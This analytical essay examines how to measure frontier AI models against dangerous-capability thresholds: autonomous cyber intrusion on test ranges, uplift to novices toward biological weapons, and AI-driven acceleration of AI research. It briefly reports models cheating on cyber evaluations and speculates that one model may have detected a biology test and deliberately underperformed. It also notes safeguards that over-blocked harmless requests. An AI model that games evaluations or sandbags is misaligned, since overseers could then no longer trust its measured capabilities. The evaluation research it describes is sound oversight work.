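The statistical test for the lowest rung uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which converts a number of successes into a range of plausible success rates. For two successes in ten runs, the 95% range is roughly 0.03 to 0.56. Anterola and colleagues would trigger the rung when the lower end of this range is above zero, so that the verdict does not depend on "a single noisy draw".

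The rule doesn't achieve this. The lower end of the range is the success rate p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. After one success in n runs, that means

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025

which gives p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n), or about 0.0025 for ten runs. This is tiny but above zero, and it remains above zero for any number of runs. After no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The rule therefore comes down to "at least one success", and a single lucky run is enough to trigger it.

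One genuine success proves that the true success rate is above zero, which is all the rung, as written, requires. But it doesn't distinguish a model that finishes once in a hundred tries from one that usually finishes. An apparent success may also not be genuine. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a confidence interval can't correct for counting a run that should have been excluded.

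A stricter rule could require the lower end of the range to be above 5%. A model would then need at least three successes in ten runs, or seven in 50, to trigger it. The table shows how often each version of the rule would trigger for models with different true completion rates.

| True completion rate | At least 1 in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 7 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 1% | under 1% |
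| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 90% |

With ten runs, the stricter rule filters out lucky results but misses two-thirds of the models that finish one time in five. It would have missed GPT-5.5 on its first result of two in ten and caught it on the later result of three. With 50 runs, the rule does well at both excluding lucky results and catching capable models, and the runs cost around $4,000 per model at Opus prices.

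Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because anyone who chooses a figure such as 5% has to defend it. That is a fair worry in a negotiation, but choosing ten runs already has a similar effect, since a developer who tests fewer times is less likely to trigger the rung. They do require examiners to fix the number of runs in advance. A review body could go further and respond to one success by inspecting the record of that run and ordering 50 more runs.

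### From completions to expected harm

To explain why the lowest rung matters, Anterola and colleagues apply their expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone can use through an online service. They assume that AI increases the number of attacks and makes low- and mid-level attackers more successful, but does not change the harm per successful attack. The formula gives an added harm of $67.9 billion a year.

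About 73% of this total comes from the least skilled attackers, who rely on phishing and common malicious software. The Last Ones instead measures the ability to carry out a long intrusion from start to finish. Further progress on the range would therefore be relevant mainly to the remaining $18.25 billion, and a reviewer looking only at the total could miss a large change in the ability to break into networks.

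The model also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI-assisted defence prevented half of the low-skill harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Even if it prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. They take this figure from a California law, SB-53, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Their total is a yearly sum of mostly small crimes, so they compare the two only as orders of magnitude.

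The chance of success is one of the weakest inputs. Anterola and colleagues take the chances of passing each phase of an attack from a study of ransomware and multiply them, which gives 0.084 for a mid-level attacker. Mythos Preview's completion rate on the range was 0.60. They treat 0.084 as a placeholder and base that part of the total on the range result, although a range without defenders probably overstates success against real companies.

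They also adjusted the illustrative starting figures for each type of attack to match an assumed worldwide total. Their one strong claim is that public access to such a model would exceed the $1 billion reference even with the lowest plausible estimate of existing cybercrime. On their central figures, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to stay below that reference. They do not know whether any existing system of customer checks achieves this. The lowest rung doesn't depend on these calculations because it is based on the change from no completions to some.

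### Tests against a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, within eight months of the first completion of The Last Ones, AISI published evidence on the highest rung. It came from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a technical fault stopping its twelfth. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval puts the true success rate at 74% or higher.

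The models received only the objective and devised their own methods. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a network configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

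Whether this counts as reaching the top rung depends on what "hardened" means. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI also uses "hardened" in its definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, and said before Astra's release that preliminary results were too strong to rule out that level. A common floor would have to specify the target's defences as exactly as the lowest rung specifies the token budget.

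Zero Energy also reveals less than The Last Ones about how close a model is to completing the attack. The completion rate went from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, with no intermediate results from which a reviewer could have seen the change coming. Examiners could count steps on The Last Ones because its builders had planted a single route. When attackers can choose their own route, as they can in a real network, there is no fixed list of steps to count.

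## Measuring how far models help novices toward biological weapons

In a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself. Proposed limits on biological weapons mostly concern the help a model gives to people, who would still have to do the laboratory work. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish how close it is to those limits.

### The user, the baseline and the model

How far a model helps someone toward a biological weapon depends on who that person is and what they could have done without it, and company thresholds differ on both points. In the wordings that Anterola and colleagues collected, Anthropic's lower threshold covers significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds". OpenAI's "High" level covers meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic and OpenAI also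 have a higher threshold, mainly for help to experts who want to develop new kinds of weapon.

A model can pass one of these thresholds while remaining well below another. In September 2026, the American radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on those models mostly at novices.

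The baseline matters just as much. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 6% with last year's AI model and 9% with this year's. This year's success rate is 4.5 times the 2021 rate but only 1.5 times last year's. A review body that moved its baseline forward every year could approve each new model as a small step while the total help kept growing.

Anyone who sets a limit on "substantial" uplift also has to specify whether it means a ratio or a difference. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is larger than a rise from 40% to 60% as a ratio (fivefold versus 1.5-fold) but smaller as a difference (0.4 versus 20 percentage points).

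### Knowledge tests

The easiest way to gather evidence is to ask the model questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with relevant doctorates scored 38%. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best were up to 60% above it. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. One of the researchers behind a laboratory trial of novices notes in a METR commentary (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

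These tests were most useful while models did badly on them. A model that knew less than a trained biologist was unlikely to teach a novice much, so companies could cite a low score as a reason to think the risk was small. They could no longer do so once models overtook experts on most of the tests in 2025.

A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't prove that a model can help a novice succeed in a laboratory, because no novice takes part in the test. Anterola and colleagues list scores of about 30% for GPT-4o, 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5, against about 22% for experts. The scores are still rising, but nobody knows which of them, if any, corresponds to a novice succeeding in a laboratory.

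### Written work by novices

Other researchers have included people in their tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks on a computer, typically one each. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the research, reports that using models roughly quadrupled accuracy. The group of ten represents few kinds of user, however many questions they answered.

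AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for a virology procedure. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the probability, and how much less depends on how well the internet-only group did. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the success rate with a model would be 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If 40% had succeeded, it would be 76%, or 1.9 times as high.

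AISI scores such plans out of ten, and a score below five means the plan lacks at least one essential part. It has also checked selected plans in a laboratory. These checks make the grading more trustworthy, but the novice who wrote a plan may still be unable to carry it out, even if it works for trained people.

Results from planning tasks have also varied. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without the models of the day. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised protocol scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could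 be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

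The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions. Their five tasks stood in for the skills needed to make a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
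|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main measure, the group with AI models did slightly worse, but nine successes among 153 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The interval for the models' effect runs from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1, which falls within that interval. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance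 of detecting it.

The trial provides better evidence of how hard the work was. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Few people in either group finished, even with a laboratory and materials supplied.

The model group made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated an 86% probability that the models helped at all on a typical task. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

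It is hard to judge how well the trial predicts real misuse. Success was easier in the trial because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks of half-days and couldn't study the subject at home, whereas a determined person could take a year.

Trials like this are also slow and expensive. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR proposes running a trial about every six months that covers several models at once, since adding a model to an existing trial is straightforward. Evidence about a model would still arrive months after its release, which is tolerable only if the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards,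 and that is impossible once the model's weights are public.

No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to have come out so far.

### Why written and practical results diverge

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations. First, experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, while a novice may not know which facts are relevant or notice when the answer is wrong. Second, the participants may have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

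AISI reports that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, however, heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. AISI's correlation could arise simply because keen participants both ask more questions and work more carefully.

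*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the notebooks and model conversations of participants in the Active Site study, and found that much of their difficulty arose before the hands-on work. Many people had taken the study's result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 of the 77 people with models had got past this choice and that 12 of those 56 completed the task, a success rate of 21% at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work, which raises the success rate to 41%.

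If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who choose correctly may also be better at lab work, but it suggests that better advice alone could have raised success considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

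Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on hands-on skill as a barrier creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who did the complex chemical work needed to build an explosive. A single success shows that the barrier isn't absolute, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

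Tests can also fall between exams and laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failed work. Such tasks can show whether a model can interpret messy evidence, but, as with an exam, no novice has to act on the answer.

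### Acting because nobody can rule the line out

Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions before the laboratory results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and in August for GPT-5. It treated GPT-5 as meeting its High threshold, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model did (quoted by Anterola and colleagues).

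The same evidence can lead companies to different decisions, depending on where they place the burden of proof. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a doubling of success. The laboratory trial estimated that success on a typical task rose by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A company that acts only on proof that the threshold has been crossed would do nothing, because part of the interval is below 2, while a company that acts unless it can rule out a crossing would add safeguards, because part of the interval is above 2.

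The choice of rule also affects how well developers measure. A small or careless study gives a wide interval, which makes it harder to show whether a model has crossed the line. If a company has to add safeguards only once it's proven that the model has crossed, it can avoid them by measuring badly. If it has to keep safeguards in place until it can rule that out, it has a reason to pay for a better study.

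The weakness of the precautionary rule is that once one model triggers it, later models tend to trigger it too. Quick tests can no longer rule out the prohibited capability, and a good trial takes longer than the time between model releases. A reviewer who sees only that a company has applied its protections to five models in a row can't tell whether the fifth is closer to that capability than the first.

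Safeguards can also block harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August 2026 because too many had been harmless, though it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology. METR argues for building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because developers need months of practice to reduce these mistaken blocks.

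Safeguards may not cover every use, even after a developer decides to apply them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in Anthropic's protections lasted from May 2025 until April 2026.

### What the companies concluded in 2026

In April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still considered the wording of the novice threshold too vague to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 passed it. By September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, whereas before it had only been unable to rule this out.

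The same document places the model, "with some uncertainty", below the higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same two verdicts. It adds that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. This detail is more useful to a reviewer than a statement that the threshold was not crossed, because the next model's examiners can check whether those weaknesses remain.

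Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

The other companies' published verdicts are less definite. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 and described its biological uplift as "modest". Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as not reaching the company's threshold. Each company judges its own models against its own threshold, so readers can't use these verdicts to rank the models by danger.

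A company can also change its threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, read literally, its threshold for novel weapons covered many existing models, because they already gave "significant help". It said that this reading did not capture the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but objects that the purpose of committing in advance is to make a company honour a threshold even when it thinks a crossing "should not count". When the wording changes, a model's distance from the old threshold can't be compared with its distance from the new one, even if the model is the same.

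### The data missing for a numerical floor

Anterola and colleagues could not set a common biological floor with the expected-harm method they used for cyberattacks, because the public evidence has several gaps:

- No available test is at once unsaturated, validated by outside researchers and wide enough to cover the whole path to an attack.
- Nobody has published agreed estimates of how much models help at each stage, especially those that depend on materials and hands-on skill.
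- There is no agreed way to test the last practical stages.
- Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to calculate how often they succeed without AI.

More research could fill the first three gaps, but the last will remain, so any figure for the starting risk will depend on expert judgement. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* similarly contrasts biological capability with cyber capability, where experts had a better-defined threshold and clearer warning signs.

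Anterola and colleagues argue that better planning help matters little while practical stages hold people back, so they want a future floor to count only uplift at the practical bottlenecks. Their argument holds for the absolute chance of success but not for the ratio. If a model raises the chance of success at planning from 20% to 80% and the practical work succeeds one time in 100, the overall chance rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is still small but four times as high. Anterola and colleagues also warn that a bottleneck is weaker than it looks if people can get around it in several ways. If three independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27%.

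The proposed floor would combine expert estimates in a simulation and trigger when the 90th percentile of the uplift ratio exceeds a figure set in advance, such as 2. At that threshold, any chance above 10% of at least a doubling would be enough. This gives "cannot rule out" a numerical definition. The 90th percentile of the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task is about 2.1, assuming the uncertainty is lognormal. The trial would therefore narrowly trigger the rule, even though it found no significant result on its main measure. This is only an illustration, because the trial tested general laboratory skills and not the full set of bottlenecks.

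Even with a precise uplift figure, evaluators would still need to estimate the resulting danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

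## The rate of progress as an indicator of automated AI research

Developers can watch for AI that builds better AI by tracking the test scores of their successive models. If AI systems do more and more of the research, the scores should start to rise faster. Developers already record these scores, so they don't need slow trials like those with novices.

The prohibited capability in this case is AI that does most of the work of building its successor. Programming tests are a poor measure of how close AI systems are to it, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, however well a model writes code. The pace of progress also matters in itself, since faster progress leaves governments and safety researchers less time between models. But a new training method, more staff or more chips can also speed up progress, so a reviewer who sees it speed up still has to find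 out why.

Developers have also surveyed their staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before full automation, which a measure of pace could detect.

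### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, effective from 8 July, has one threshold for automated AI research and two ways to meet it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

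For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It compares the new rate with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest progress it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

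Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' worth is therefore 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, so reaching the threshold would require three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

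A company that met the first condition would be very close to the line, while the second can apply earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accordingly calls Anthropic's threshold an "early warning threshold". Anthropic's list no longer has a separate, lower threshold, although the company notes that it may be sensible to add some. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold into two levels, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research.

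Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, defines two capability levels. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, and the framework gives two signs of it. The leading sign is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging sign is a model that produces a full generation of improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months.

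### Looking for a break in the trend

To measure a change of pace, a reviewer needs a scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal progress. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doesn't quite provide one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improve steadily would therefore seem to speed up as they pass through the easier range, and a reviewer could mistake this for a sign of automated research.

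With a scale chosen, the reviewer fits a straight line to the scores from the period before AI contributed much, fits another to the later scores, and compares the slopes. Take nine invented models, released one per quarter:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 104 | 107 | 112 | 115 | 122 | 130 | 136 | 144 |

The best-fitting line through the first five scores rises by 3.8 points a quarter, and the line through the last four rises by 7.2, so progress has become 1.9 times as fast. The scores lie so close to the two lines that the change is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only nine models, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.6 to 2.2, so the true ratio could be above or below a threshold of 2.

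The ratio also depends on where the reviewer places the break. If model 6 counts as part of the old trend, the earlier slope becomes 4.2, the later slope 7.0, and the ratio 1.7.

The scores don't show why the pace changed. Suppose the developer also hired heavily after model 5, and its managers guess that hiring alone would have raised progress from 3.8 to 4.5 points a quarter. If that guess is right, AI accounts for at most 2.7 of the extra 3.4 points, or about 80%.

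### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has carried out the most thorough assessment of this kind so far, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It had scores for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

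METR used the AECI to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The AECI combines many benchmarks into one scale and is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
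| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate depends more on the choice of method than on statistical noise, and ranges from hardly any acceleration to progress nearly three times as fast.

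Adding unreleased models also changed the estimate, raising it from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. An inspector limited to public models would therefore have had a weaker case for acceleration.

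METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old rate. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% would be enough. If AI alone had to double the pace, total progress would need to reach 2.25 times the old rate, assuming AI's share stayed at 80%.

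METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

The public can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information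 that could speed up other developers. That is a real concern, because a full account of how a company accelerated its research could help rivals do the same. But the published AECI scores mainly support the finding that progress accelerated, and readers must largely take METR's word for the 80% figure.

### Rival explanations of the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that doesn't involve automated research. Scores for the best models across the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The change came from OpenAI's models, and the rate of progress for Anthropic's models didn't double until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, which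 weren't good enough in 2024 to cause it, so Anthropic's may have come from adopting the same training method later.

This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since the earlier period would then contain OpenAI's fast progress. METR itself offers two other possibilities. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

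The two explanations imply somewhat different trends. A one-off change of method should produce a steeper but steady trend, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make it keep getting steeper. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line in Anthropic's scores since the break, although the data are sparse. But a straight line doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers then need more and more help just to maintain the new pace.

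dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the scores quite well. Such a jump could come from building a larger kind of model. If so, a straight line through the whole period would count a one-time gain as part of a lasting trend.

More data may not settle the matter soon, because the tests are becoming saturated and could miss an acceleration. METR warns that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models from 20 November, likewise concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

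### Six verdicts on one threshold

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers reached the following conclusions about the threshold.

| Date | Who judged | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Models as of 15 July | Not met; acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR | Models as of 15 July | Plausibly met |
| 5 November | METR | Progress up to October | About twice the old pace, very uncertain |
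| 6 November | Cotra | METR's public findings | Apparently already met |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Expected models and the overall rate of progress | Met |

Anthropic's private view in August was less firm than its public one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

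METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a verdict that depends on that difference is close to arbitrary.

METR and Anthropic disagreed less about July than the table suggests. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time. Cotra was judging the situation after three more months of progress and had not seen the unredacted evidence. METR's review and Cotra's article concern the same doubling of progress, so they do not place Anthropic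 at two different levels of danger.

The choice of baseline leaves more room for disagreement. METR's baseline is the average pace over about nineteen months, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without much help from AI. If that fastest pace was, say, 15% above the average, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1.65, which is well below the threshold. METR notes that its estimate could also be too high if the baseline period was unusually slow. On the other hand, AI may already have been speeding up research in 2025. If it made progress in the baseline period 10% faster, the true acceleration is about 2.1, and Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

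The policy is also ambiguous about what counts as progress. It refers to AI capabilities in aggregate, but the AECI covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. A reader who takes "aggregate" to include messy, open-ended work could accept the figure of 1.9 and still consider the question open.

The last two verdicts differ because one concerns a single model and the other a company's rate of progress. The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. In its stock-market filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. Considering expectations allows an earlier warning, because a benchmark trend can show that research has sped up only after the faster research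 has produced better models. Anthropic admitted in a filing of 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Expected acceleration is also harder to check than past progress. An outside body can recalculate past progress if it has the scores, but it can judge a forecast only by the reasoning behind it. Anthropic has not specified which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and the forecasts that METR saw are among the redacted material.

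### From the speed of researchers to the speed of progress

Help from AI has a weak effect on the pace of progress, at least at first, because researchers' work is only one input. Researchers also need computation for their experiments, and models improve through larger training runs as well as better algorithms.

Cotra uses a simple economic model to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If progress has doubled because of software alone, algorithmic progress must be going two to three times as fast. In her model, labour and experimental computation are equally important, so that

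speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental computation)

If computation is unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to around ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find. She calls the figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

Other evidence is compatible with a large effect but does not establish one that big. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code contributed per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to the eightfold figure, and all of them implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled. This result assumes that the new code is as good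 and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

A direct measure of the share of research done by AI could give an earlier signal than the pace of progress. Anthropic published such a measure in September 2026. To see why it might help, suppose that AI does a share s of the researchers' work in almost no time, while the rest takes as long as before. Labour then speeds up by

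1 ÷ (1 − s)

Cotra's square-root rule converts this into algorithmic progress. If algorithms and training computation normally contribute equally to progress, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, the overall speed-up is the average of 1 and the algorithmic speed-up.

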